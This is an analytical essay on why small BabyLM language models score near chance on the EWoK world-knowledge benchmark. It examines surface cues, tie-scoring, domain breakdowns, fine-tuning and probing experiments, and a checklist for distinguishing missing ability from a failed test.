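A learner with no built-in preference for grammar could still master agreement first. Almost every English sentence with a present-tense verb offers some evidence about agreement, so a 10-million-word corpus contains many examples, but very few sentences show what happens to a piano's position when someone turns. To show that the architecture itself favours grammar, researchers would have to compare a grammatical rule with a fact about the world that is equally common in the text and equally complex.

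The 2024 entries give little reason to attribute the near-chance scores to one architecture. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* covers several types of transformer as well as recurrent networks, an older family that processes text one token at a time. Most entries of all types scored near 50% on EWoK, and architecture had no statistically significant effect on the average score across the text tests.

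The best model on the 2026 Strict leaderboard has a special channel for relations between words. But it has three times as many parameters as the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the design.

### The French model that stayed at chance

Wasserman and Beauchemin tried to supply the missing knowledge. Their French model scored 50.95% on EWoK. They then trained a version on a corpus that included 38 million words of Wikipedia selected with EWoK in mind. They also tried two additions to the prompt that required no retraining: French–English word pairs and the top three results of a text search.

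None of this seemed to work. Wasserman and Beauchemin report that every score fell between 47.90% and 52.10%, the range expected from guessing on 2,200 comparisons. They conclude that the right tool for world knowledge "does not exist within the BabyLM envelope" and that only more parameters or more data would help.

The EWoK items were probably in English, which alone could explain the result. Wasserman and Beauchemin never state the language, but they describe translating BLiMP and GLUE into French, mention no translation of EWoK, and say they expected a French model to score near chance on the English tests. A person who reads only French would also score about 50% on English items, whatever they knew about the subject. If the items were in English, adding more French Wikipedia to the training text wouldn't help.

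If the items were in French after all, the translation could be a problem. The same model scored 34% on translated grammar and dialogue questions, where guessing would score 50%. Wasserman and Beauchemin attribute that result to the translation, where the wrong answers tended to contain more common words.

The added Wikipedia text may also have been unsuitable. The researchers selected it by vocabulary related to EWoK's physical, social and spatial domains, a method with the same weakness as the organisers' filter. An encyclopaedia article can contain many spatial words without explaining what happens when someone turns around.

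Their own results also contain an exception to the claim that every score fell within the range for guessing.

| Version of the French model | EWoK |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.95 |
| Targeted Wikipedia, instruction text and a smaller tokenizer | 50.59 |
| Original recipe with the sentences in a different order | 51.59 |
| Reordered version with targeted Wikipedia replacing other Wikipedia text | 52.32 |

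The 50.59% given for targeted Wikipedia in the summary of the null result comes from a version that also had a different tokenizer and a large amount of instruction text. The version that changed only the Wikipedia text scored 52.32%, just above the stated limit for guessing.

This doesn't show that the added text worked. Wasserman and Beauchemin list six versions of the model, and if all six were guessing independently, at least one would fall outside the 95% range about a quarter of the time. The gain over the matching version is 0.73 points, while reordering the sentences alone changed the score by 0.64. The experiment is too noisy to detect a small benefit, so it doesn't rule one out.

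The broader claim about the BabyLM budget is also too strong, because GPT-BERT in 2024 and the best model of 2026 both scored above chance on EWoK within that budget.

### Tracing a score to particular texts

All of these comparisons change large parts of the training text at once. The organisers suggest using data attribution in future work, a group of methods that estimate how individual training texts affected a model's output. For a piano item that a model gets right, attribution might lead to passages about people turning, or only to passages that share words with the item. For an item it gets wrong, researchers could check whether the corpus contains any useful passages.

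Results on training text chosen or written by entrants are encouraging but too general to show whether adding world knowledge helps. In 2024, entries whose teams created their own datasets scored 4.8 points higher on average across the text tests, after the organisers adjusted for each team's other methods, but *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* doesn't report the effect on EWoK separately. Phi-1.5 and the models trained on synthetic dialogue come closer to answering the question, because their developers wanted text with varied everyday content, but the models also learned a great deal of general English from that text.

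A narrower experiment would add passages to the training text that explain some EWoK concepts but not others. If low scores came from knowledge missing in the corpus, they should rise mainly on the explained concepts. Planting known facts this way can also check whether the test detects knowledge. The passages would need different wording from the test, or the model could improve just by becoming familiar with EWoK's sentences.

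## Does a score above chance show understanding?

A model can score 50% on EWoK while knowing some of the answers, and it can score 58% without understanding any of the situations. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and decides the rest by a surface cue, such as which words often occur together. If the cue favours the right answer on a share f of the remaining comparisons, the model's accuracy is

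k + (1 − k)f.

The earlier estimates of how much a model knows assumed that f is 0.5, as it is for coin flips. If so, GPT-BERT's score of 58.4% in 2024 means that it knew about 17% of the answers. But a model that knows nothing would get the same score by following a surface cue that favours the right answer 58.4% of the time. To interpret the score, we need to know roughly how well surface cues work on EWoK.

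### What predicts a right answer

In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova and colleagues analysed which properties of an item predict whether the larger models get it right. The domain mattered, and so did whether the two versions of the item differ by a concept, such as left and right, or only by the order of two names. Word frequency and sentence length also predicted success, though neither has anything to do with whether a model understands concepts such as turning or deceiving.

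The most revealing predictor was a bag-of-words baseline. Models did better on items that the baseline got right, whereas people's success didn't depend on it. A bag-of-words method ignores word order. It typically represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists for the context and for the target, and measures how similar the two averages are. It can link "melted" with "hot", but it can't identify who did what to whom.

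This suggests that the models relied partly on word associations. The contrast with people is a little weaker than it looks, because people got about 95% of the test right, which left few failures for any predictor to explain.

Domain still predicted the models' success after the researchers controlled for the surface cues. So the gap between social interactions, the easiest domain, and spatial relations, the hardest, doesn't come only from longer sentences or rarer words. It could reflect differences in what the models know, but a control only accounts for the cues that researchers measure. A model can also learn associations that depend on word order, which a bag-of-words baseline misses.

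### How word matching can score 39%

The baseline scored 39%, well below the 50% that guessing would earn. The likeliest reason is the way EWoK counts ties. Consider an item of this kind, invented for illustration:

- Context 1 (C1): Ali is the boss of Maria.
- Context 2 (C2): Maria is the boss of Ali.
- Target 1 (T1): Ali gives orders to Maria.
- Target 2 (T2): Maria gives orders to Ali.

Both contexts contain the same words, so a bag-of-words method gives them equal similarity to each target. EWoK's rule requires the correct context to score strictly higher, so both comparisons count as wrong and the item scores zero.

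If the targets contain the same words but the contexts don't, the method favours the same context for both targets and earns exactly half a point. Word associations can raise or lower the score only when both the contexts and the targets differ in their words.

If ties count as wrong, a baseline that ties on a share t of the comparisons and gets a share a of the others right scores a(1 − t). A baseline that guesses on the others would score 39% if 22% of all comparisons were ties. A baseline that gets 60% of the others right would also score 39% if 35% of all comparisons were ties. With half credit for ties, these two baselines would score 50% and 56.5%.

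This explanation is an inference from the scoring rule and the templates, not a finding of Ivanova and colleagues. Rounding errors could break some of the ties at random, and the wording of some items may favor the wrong target. In the piano item, "turns left" shares a word with the wrong target, "left of Ali". Rerunning the baseline and counting the ties could separate these explanations.

A BabyLM model that scores 54% may lead the word-matching baseline by 15 points only because ties count as wrong. That rule lowers the baseline's score but barely affects a neural network, which reads words in order and almost never ties. If the baseline would score 56.5% with half credit for ties, the model's score doesn't show that it can do more than match words. Items whose contexts differ only in the order of two names are better evidence of understanding, because a model can't get them right from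 word associations alone.

### The same questions with different names

The scores of phi-1.5 and its successor phi-2 varied by about 7 points across five versions of EWoK, which differ only in the names, objects and places used to fill its templates. Luck explains only part of this variation. Each version has about 875 items, and at phi-1.5's accuracy, luck alone would typically produce a gap of 2.5 to 3.5 points between the best and worst scores on five separate tests of that size. The gap should be even smaller here because the five versions contain the same underlying questions. Some combinations of people and objects may be harder to picture, but much of the variation probably comes from how the models respond to particular words.

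EWoK fills each template in five ways, so a stricter score could credit a template only if the model earns the full point on all five versions. Random guessing would achieve this on average once in 1,024 templates, and EWoK has 880. A BabyLM model that passed several dozen would clearly not be guessing, but it might still be using a surface cue, since "lifted" and "away from the ground" are associated whatever the object is.

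### Where GPT-BERT gains its points

*GPT or BERT* (2024), by GPT-BERT's developers Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier and David Samuel, reports the model's EWoK score in each domain. The table adds the number of comparisons in each, from the organisers' 2024 counts.

| Domain | Comparisons | GPT-BERT, 10M words | GPT-BERT, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 294 | 65.6 | 77.2 |
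| Material dynamics | 770 | 58.1 | 72.3 |
| Social properties | 328 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| Spatial relations | 490 | 53.9 | 60.8 |
| Social relations | 1,548 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| Agent properties | 2,210 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| Physical interactions | 556 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Quantitative properties | 314 | 55.7 | 52.5 |
| Material properties | 170 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Physical dynamics | 120 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| Physical relations | 818 | 49.9 | 48.3 |

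The plain averages of the two columns are 54.6% and 58.4%, the same as GPT-BERT's published scores, so the Challenge's average weights each domain equally. If it weighted each comparison equally, the scores would drop to about 52.9% and 57.4%, because GPT-BERT does best in some of the smaller domains.

The model's overall score of 58.4% reflects uneven performance across domains rather than a little knowledge of everything. It does well in two domains, moderately in three and about as well as guessing in the other six. Social interactions and material dynamics account for more than half of its total margin over 50%. The scores in these two domains are about three or more standard errors above chance, even if we count each template as a single observation.

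These are also two of the domains in which larger models do best, and word associations probably help in both. In material dynamics, knowing which verbs go with which materials can be enough, as "pour" goes with "liquid". After training on 100 million words, the organisers' two text baselines also beat chance there, scoring 55.8% and 55.5%, compared with about 52% overall. In social interactions, words for helping probably occur near words for other friendly acts, though nobody has shown that this explains GPT-BERT's score of 77.2%.

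Spatial relations fit this account less well. Larger models averaged only 62% on them, and GPT-BERT scored 60.8%. The domain has only 49 templates, and if we treat each template as one independent observation, a guesser could score anywhere from 36% to 64%. GPT-BERT's score would be far above chance if we treated every comparison as independent. Social relations are more promising. That domain has at least 155 templates, and GPT-BERT's 58.9% would be about 2.2 standard errors above chance even when we cautiously count by template. It includes the contrast between a boss and a subordinate, where a model may have to keep track of who has which role. GPT-BERT's score on the items that only exchange two names would show whether it can keep track of roles.

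Text generated by GPT-BERT shows that a model can learn which words go together without learning how the things they name are related. In a passage about Latin America, it puts Cusco, a Peruvian city, in Guatemala, and puts Rio de Janeiro at the southern tip of the Amazon basin. *GPT or BERT* describes the text as on topic but factually wrong. The passage is about geography, not the everyday concepts in EWoK, but a model with the same kind of partial knowledge could do well on items that need only an association.

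More parameters may strengthen such associations. Gülbahar and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on COMPS, which measures whether a model matches concepts with plausible properties. When the training text contained 50 or 100 million words, COMPS scores kept rising with model size after grammar scores had levelled off. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise associations. The same could be true of the 2026 EWoK leader, which has three times as many parameters as the organisers' baseline.

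### Cues that lower a score

Surface cues can also push a score below chance, as with the French model's 34% on translated grammar and dialogue questions. In an example from Wasserman and Beauchemin, the verb means to kiss or embrace, so the sentence with a doctor (*médecin*) is correct and the one with a chair (*chaise*) is wrong. The model preferred the sentence with *chaise*, the more frequent word.

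The model scored 86% on minimal pairs written in French, so its 34% on the translated pairs mostly reflects how those pairs were built rather than poor French grammar. By the formula above, a model with no relevant knowledge would score 34% if the cue favoured the right answer on 34% of the items. A model that knew 17.5% of the answers would also score 34% if the cue favoured the right answer on 20% of the rest.

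In another of the model's results, a cue works in the opposite direction. Some of the French pairs test whether a model gives a lower probability to English borrowings that Quebec's language office rejects. The model scored 80% on these, but Wasserman and Beauchemin point out that many borrowings have un-French sound patterns. A model that has learned what French words normally look like would give those borrowings a lower probability without knowing the official rules.

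Models can also score below 50% on tests that haven't been translated. On the harder of two English subtasks that match answers to questions, *GPT or BERT* reports that the organisers' next-word baseline scored 41.2% after training on 10 million words and 44.8% after 100 million. GPT-BERT scored 54.5% and 59.4% on the same subtask. Scores on small subtasks are noisy, but the baseline was below 50% at both training sizes, so it may well be following a misleading cue.

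Misleading cues can hide a model's knowledge completely, even when they are only slightly more common than helpful ones. Suppose a model taking a two-choice test knows the answer to one question in six, and on the rest follows a cue that favours the right answer 40% of the time. Its accuracy is then exactly 50%, the same as guessing, so neither its knowledge nor the bias that cancels it out shows in the score.

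Under EWoK's own rule, each comparison has the same target on both sides, so the frequency cue in the French test can't work this way, but repetition can. A model that favours repeated words gets the piano item wrong, but it would get full marks on an item where the cup is on Ali's left or right and the question is whether the cup is left or right of Ali. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, it would score 50%.

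If cues in different domains pulled in opposite directions, a model would score well above 50% in some domains and well below it in others. After training on 10 million words, the organisers' gap-filling baseline scored between 42.5% and 53.4% across the 11 domains. The lowest score came from the domain with only 120 comparisons, and scores vary more by chance in small domains. To allow for this, we can divide each score's distance from 50% by its standard error, square the results and add them up. Guessing would give an average total of 11. The total is about 12 for the gap-filling baseline and about 6 for the next-word baseline, both well within the normal range for guessing. Opposing cues could still cancel out within a domain, but we would need the answers to individual items to check.

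### Items on which people disagree with the key

People scored 95.1%, partly because their ratings didn't always match the intended answers. For instance, "The piano is right of Ali" can also mean that the piano is to the right of Ali from an onlooker's point of view. A model that agreed with people on every item would also score 95.1%, so that is a fairer ceiling than 100%.

Disputed items, where people reject the intended answer, have little effect on scores near chance. Suppose they make up a share d of the comparisons, and a model is as likely to agree with people on these as on the rest. Scoring the model against the answer key instead of people's judgements then multiplies its distance from 50% by 1 − 2d. Even if disputed items account for all of the 4.9 points that people lost, this factor is about 0.90. GPT-BERT's margin of 8.4 points above chance would become 9.3 if we scored it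 against people's judgements, and a model at exactly 50% would stay there.

Disputed items matter more when we examine a model's individual answers. If a model gives the intended answer where most people reject that answer, it is more plausible that the model relied on a surface cue.

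## Can fine-tuning or internal probes find knowledge that the score misses?

EWoK scoring uses a trained model's probabilities without changing its parameters. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task, or train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Both methods might find knowledge that the probabilities don't show. But both involve training on examples, so the fine-tuned model or the probe can also learn the knowledge from those examples, even if the original model lacked it.

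### What fine-tuning did for GLUE

The BabyLM organisers switched from prompting to fine-tuning for GLUE, adding a small output layer to each model and training it to choose the right label. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports averages of 81.5% for GPT-BERT and 68.4% for the best baseline in the Strict track, and 76.5% and 63.3% in Strict-Small. The baselines had often scored at chance when prompted, but fine-tuning also trained the models on the tasks.

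Fine-tuning could give a model a lot of practice. In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The full training set has about 393,000 examples of roughly 30 words each, or about 12 million words. That is more than the Strict-Small corpus, though the organisers' vocabulary filter may have removed many of the examples. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues limited each task to 10,000 training examples to save computation, which still leaves about 300,000 words for MNLI.

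The French model MéTRON-FR shows how much fine-tuning can teach. It was trained only on French, and without fine-tuning it scored 32% on English MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. After Wasserman and Beauchemin fine-tuned it on English examples, it averaged 63.3% over five runs. The model can't have had much hidden ability in English, so it must have learned from the examples some English or which words tend to go with which label.

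On three other tasks, fine-tuning in English seems to have hardly helped. The table compares the French model's scores with the approximate score for always giving the most common answer in the standard version of each task.

| Task | Always the most common answer | Fine-tuned on English examples | Fine-tuned on French translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| RTE | 53 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
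| MRPC | 68 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| MNLI | 35 | 63.3 | 52.2 |

Fine-tuning can raise a model's BoolQ score from 45% when prompted to 62% just by teaching it that "yes" is the more common answer. EWoK is less exposed to this problem because its items are paired.

The French translations raised the first three scores by another three to five points, as one would expect if the model had relevant abilities in French. But Wasserman and Beauchemin didn't try the same translated examples on a model trained in English, so they can't rule out that the translations are simply easier to learn from.

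### When fine-tuning misses an ability

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out something a model has learned. MéTRON-FR gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability in 86% of French minimal pairs drawn from a grammar guide by Quebec's language office. Wasserman and Beauchemin then fine-tuned it to label single sentences from the same guide as acceptable or unacceptable. It labeled 69.7% correctly, but 69.5% of those sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" would do about as well. It scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relation between its labels and the correct ones and 1 means perfect agreement.

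Labelling one sentence is harder than comparing two, which probably explains part of the gap. But someone who saw only the fine-tuned result might conclude that the model knew almost no French grammar. Similarly, if a BabyLM model stayed at 50% on EWoK after fine-tuning, that wouldn't prove it lacked the knowledge.

### Which models fine-tuning can help

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied larger models that score at chance. The researchers used copies of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models saved at different points in training. The finished models had trained on about a trillion tokens, several thousand times as many as the Strict corpus contains. The researchers tested the saved copies on school mathematics, exam questions, common-sense questions and judgements of grammatical acceptability.

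When prompted with a few worked examples, all the 3-billion-parameter copies scored at or near chance on all four tests. After fine-tuning, some clearly beat chance. The weakest copies still failed the mathematics and exam tests, but weaker copies could succeed with more fine-tuning data. On grammatical acceptability, every copy tested succeeded after fine-tuning on all the available data.

Whether fine-tuning works depends on what a model has already learned. Success is therefore some evidence about the original model, but it doesn't show what that model had learned. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change already under way in the model.

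They did find that a very restricted form of fine-tuning works nearly as well. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and learns a simple correction to each large table of numbers in the network. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers, whereas the simplest LoRA correction, called rank 1, has only 2,000. On the exam questions, rank-1 LoRA helped weak models about as much as full fine-tuning did. The weak models didn't get above chance when training left their parameters unchanged and learned only a short string of artificial tokens to put before the question.

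### Telling elicitation from teaching

If a model already has an ability, a few examples or a few adjusted parameters should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, the same as 200 characters of plain text, so they can't hold much new knowledge.

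Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns from its fine-tuning examples in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, researchers record how improbable it finds the right answer. If it gives the answer probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. They add up these costs over all n examples and subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model:

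excess description length = (sum of the costs before training on each example) − n × (average cost of a new example after training).

Suppose two models start at chance on a two-choice test, so their loss is 1 bit per answer. After fine-tuning, both give the right answer a probability of 90%, which is a loss of about 0.15 bits. The first model changes abruptly after 10 examples, so its excess is 10 × 0.85, or about 8.5 bits. The second makes the same change after 2,000 examples, so its excess is about 1,700 bits. Both have the same accuracy before and after fine-tuning, but the second took 200 times as much information from the examples. If the labels were random, neither model could get better at new examples, and the expected excess would be zero.

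Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and simplified models of learning. *Bits That Count* applies it to real language models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

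A low number of bits doesn't prove hidden knowledge on EWoK, for two reasons. First, the model may have learned only how to answer. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a task's format also produces a quick early gain, and they recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer. Second, a few examples might be enough to teach a rule as short as "an object in front of you ends up on the side opposite your turn", so improvement on concepts missing from the examples is still better evidence.

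Methods that work on large models may also fail on small ones. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model, but related models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. Rank-1 LoRA on the 32-billion-parameter model trained about 10 million parameters, which is only 0.03% of the number that full fine-tuning would train but a third of the size of the Strict-Small GPT-BERT baseline.

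### How a probe works

A probe leaves the language model unchanged. As the model processes a text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers save these lists for many examples and label each one with a property, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the lists, and test it on examples it hasn't seen. If it succeeds, the lists contain information about the property, but the classifier may have learned most of the task itself from the labels.

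Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between a probe's score on the real task and its score on the control task, called selectivity, shows how far its success goes beyond what it could have memorised.

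Researchers tested linear probes and probes with a hidden layer on ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. A linear probe gives each number in the model's internal representation a weight and adds up the results, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
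| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well at learning random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that kept ELMo's trained word representations but had random parameters in the layers that combine words. The linear probe still scored 96.3% on parts of speech. A word's identity is nearly enough to determine its part of speech, so a high score is weak evidence that ELMo learned grammar from context. Finding the word that each word grammatically depends on requires more information from the rest of the sentence. On that task, probes scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the partly untrained network.

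Control tasks have their own problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, although other tests indicated that it learned unusually little of the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the model's own representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to communicate the labels with the probe's help. Like the measure for fine-tuning, this accounts for the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, recommends them.

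### Probing for the piano

To test whether a BabyLM model works out where Ali's piano is, we could train a probe to predict the piano's side from the model's activity after "Ali turns left" or "Ali turns right". The probe would probably succeed, but it could do so just by detecting the last word and learning that "left" means the piano is on the right.

A better test would also vary where the piano starts:

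| Piano starts | Ali turns | Piano ends up |
|---|---|---|
| In front | Left | On the right |
| In front | Right | On the left |
| Behind | Left | On the left |
| Behind | Right | On the right |

Predicting the answer now requires both the starting place and the turn. If the model's activity only recorded these two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, because it can add up evidence but can't make the meaning of one fact depend on the other. A score well above 75% would mean the model had combined them.

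Even that wouldn't show that training had taught the model about turning. Networks with random parameters also mix their inputs, and some of the mixtures may contain the combination that the probe needs. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. If the trained model does much better, including on objects and sentence patterns that the probe hasn't seen, it has probably learned to combine the two facts. But it might still not use the result when it calculates the probability of the target, and then its EWoK score would stay near 50%.

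### Facts that models store but don't express

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here that probes can find knowledge missing from a model's output. It tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Models of this kind train on trillions of tokens. The roughly 1,700 questions covered people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels.

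For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured how often each of four scoring methods ranked the correct answer higher. Three methods used only the model's output: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would write "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth was a linear probe that read the model's internal activity.

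One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, the "True" method five, and the probe all eight.

The probe beat the best output-based method for all three models on all four kinds of fact, by a relative 40% on average, which is equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 7% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones.

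These results matter for EWoK because it uses log-probability scoring, one of the methods that missed some of the knowledge. The "True" method did better than log-probability in every case, but it requires a model that can answer a written question.

But recalling a fact is different from judging a new situation. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 other questions and excluded the facts in the test. The probe could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from those questions, so that information had to come from the language model. EWoK's questions, however, follow general rules, and the context supplies the details. A probe trained on enough examples of turning can itself learn the rule and apply it to a new person and a new piano, even if the language model never learned it.

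The study's models were also trained on far more text than a BabyLM model. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens may well have seen many facts that it can't easily produce, while a 30-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words may never have seen the relevant facts. The study shows that a gap between stored and expressed knowledge is possible, but gives little indication of how large it would be in a BabyLM model.

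### Fine-tuning on one part of EWoK and testing on another

An experiment on EWoK could use the safeguards from this work. Researchers would fine-tune a BabyLM model on 10 of the 11 domains, training it to classify whether a target fits its context, and test it on the remaining domain. They would repeat this until they had tested each domain once. Some domains share ideas, as physical relations and spatial relations do, so it would be safer to leave those out together.

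They would also need to vary the number of examples, starting with a few dozen, to see how much training any improvement takes.

Researchers should then try the same fine-tuning on at least two control models. An untrained network of the same design would show how much a model can learn from the examples alone. MéTRON-FR could be the second control, because it has learned a language from a similar amount of text, with hardly any exposure to English. If it improved as much as a model trained on English, the gain couldn't come from what the English corpus had taught about the test concepts.

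| Result in the domain left out | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The English model improves after a few dozen examples, and the controls don't | It already had relevant knowledge that the usual score missed |
| The English model improves only after thousands of examples, and the controls don't | It had useful language skills, but fine-tuning taught it how to apply them |
| All the models improve about equally | The items share a surface cue, such as avoiding repeated words |
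| None improve, but all improve on new templates in the training domains | Fine-tuning taught the concepts in the examples, and no hidden knowledge appeared |
| None improve, even in the training domains | The fine-tuning method failed, so the result says little about knowledge |

The first result would still be ambiguous, because a model might improve by learning to use the context more, even if it had little knowledge of the concepts. Comparing domains would help, because using the context more should raise scores where the model has the relevant knowledge and leave them near 50% elsewhere.

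A useful answer would require testing each model on all 880 templates. If the templates are independent, two models' scores must differ by about 4.7 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random starts would show how much of any difference comes from the training run, but it wouldn't make up for having too few templates.

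## How can a missing ability be told from a failed test?

A score near chance is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test would probably have detected the ability in a model that had it. Suppose that, of 200 small models, 100 have some piece of spatial knowledge and 100 lack it. If the test detects the knowledge in 90 of the models that have it, the other 10 will score near chance, as will all 100 that lack it. A near-chance score then raises the probability that a model lacks the knowledge from 50% to 100/110, or 91%. If the test detects the knowledge in only 30 of the models that have it, the other 70 will score near chance, and the probability rises only to 100/170, or 59%.

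These detection rates are only examples, and the calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge always scores near chance. A few such models will beat chance through luck or a surface cue. If five of the 100 did, the results would be 90% and 58%, so the assumption matters little here, and much less than the detection rate. With even starting odds and a detection rate of s, the probability that the knowledge is missing after a near-chance score is 1/(2 − s).

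For a model whose true accuracy on EWoK is 52%, the detection rate is 94% if all comparisons are independent and 22% if only templates are. A near-chance score would therefore leave us 94% sure in the first case, and 56% sure in the second, that the model lacks even that much knowledge. Repeating a weak test raises confidence slowly. If a test detects the knowledge three times in ten, it would take seven independent near-chance results to be as convincing as one from a test that detects it nine times in ten, and rerunning the same items doesn't produce independent results.

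### An order for the checks

Researchers can raise the detection rate, or at least measure it, by checking the ways a test can fail. It makes sense to start with easy checks, such as whether the scoring works, because a scoring fault would distort all the later results.

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does an untrained model score about 50%, with few ties? | A gross scoring fault is unlikely | The score means little until someone fixes the code or the items |
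| Are there enough independent items to detect a small ability? | Bad luck is an unlikely explanation | A score near 50% can't show that the ability is missing |
| Does the model handle the test's words and sentence forms? | Unfamiliar language is a less likely obstacle | The problem may be the language, not world knowledge |
| Does a similar model that certainly has the knowledge pass? | The test can detect the knowledge in such a model | A low score is no evidence that the knowledge is missing |
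| Does the score rise when researchers remove a task demand? | The model had knowledge that the demand was hiding | That demand alone doesn't explain the low score |
| Does it rise when they add training text that teaches the relation? | The architecture can learn the relation, so the original text probably taught too little of it | A shortage of such text isn't the only problem |
| Does brief fine-tuning help on concepts left out of the examples, and help the control models less? | The original model probably had relevant knowledge | Hidden knowledge becomes less likely, if the fine-tuning worked on its own concepts |

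### Scoring a model that knows nothing

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* shows how ties alone could lift EWoK scores to 60–70%. Testing an untrained network is a quick way to look for such faults. Its parameters are random, so it has no world knowledge, and any score far from chance must come from the scoring or the items.

*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports results on entity tracking, another BabyLM test, in which a model chooses among five descriptions of what a box contains. Guessing would score 20%, but untrained masked models scored about 42%. The paper attributes this to how pseudo log-likelihood scoring interacts with the answers' length and word frequency. Training lowered the scores. The models also did best on items with the most moves to follow and worst on items with none, the opposite of what one would expect if they were following the moves.

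EWoK is less exposed to this problem if the evaluator scores the same target in both contexts, because the target's length and word frequency then cancel out. But testing an untrained model can't detect biases that a model learns during training, such as a preference for common words. A score of 50% before training therefore shows that the scoring code doesn't favor one answer, but some items may still do so once the model is trained.

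### What neighbouring tests isolate

The other BabyLM tests share parts of EWoK's task, so they help identify which part a model fails. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Gülbahar and colleagues, and *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) give scores for the same models on four of these tests. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* is the source of the Llama model, which was trained on 37 million words.

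| Model | Training words | BLiMP (chance 50) | EWoK (chance 50) | COMPS (chance 50) | Entity tracking (chance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline, 2026 | 10M | 65.2 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 19.1 |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 10M | 64.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-BERT, next-word version, 2025 | 10M | 71.7 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 34.6 |
| AMLM Hard Decay | 10M | 71.4 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama, 360M parameters | 37M | 74.3 | 50.8 | 53.9 | 17.0 |
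| GPT-2 baseline, 2026 | 100M | 74.7 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 100M | 78.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-BERT, next-word version, 2025 | 100M | 79.3 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| RecursiveGPT-Large | 100M | 80.7 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 32.7 |

The BLiMP scores show that log-probability scoring works on these models, since even those trained on 10 million words score well above 50%. But each BLiMP sentence stands alone, so success doesn't show that a model can use one sentence to judge another, as EWoK requires. A closer check would be to build grammar pairs from EWoK's own sentences, such as "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano are right of Ali". A model that failed those would have trouble with the sentence form itself, whether or not it understood turning.

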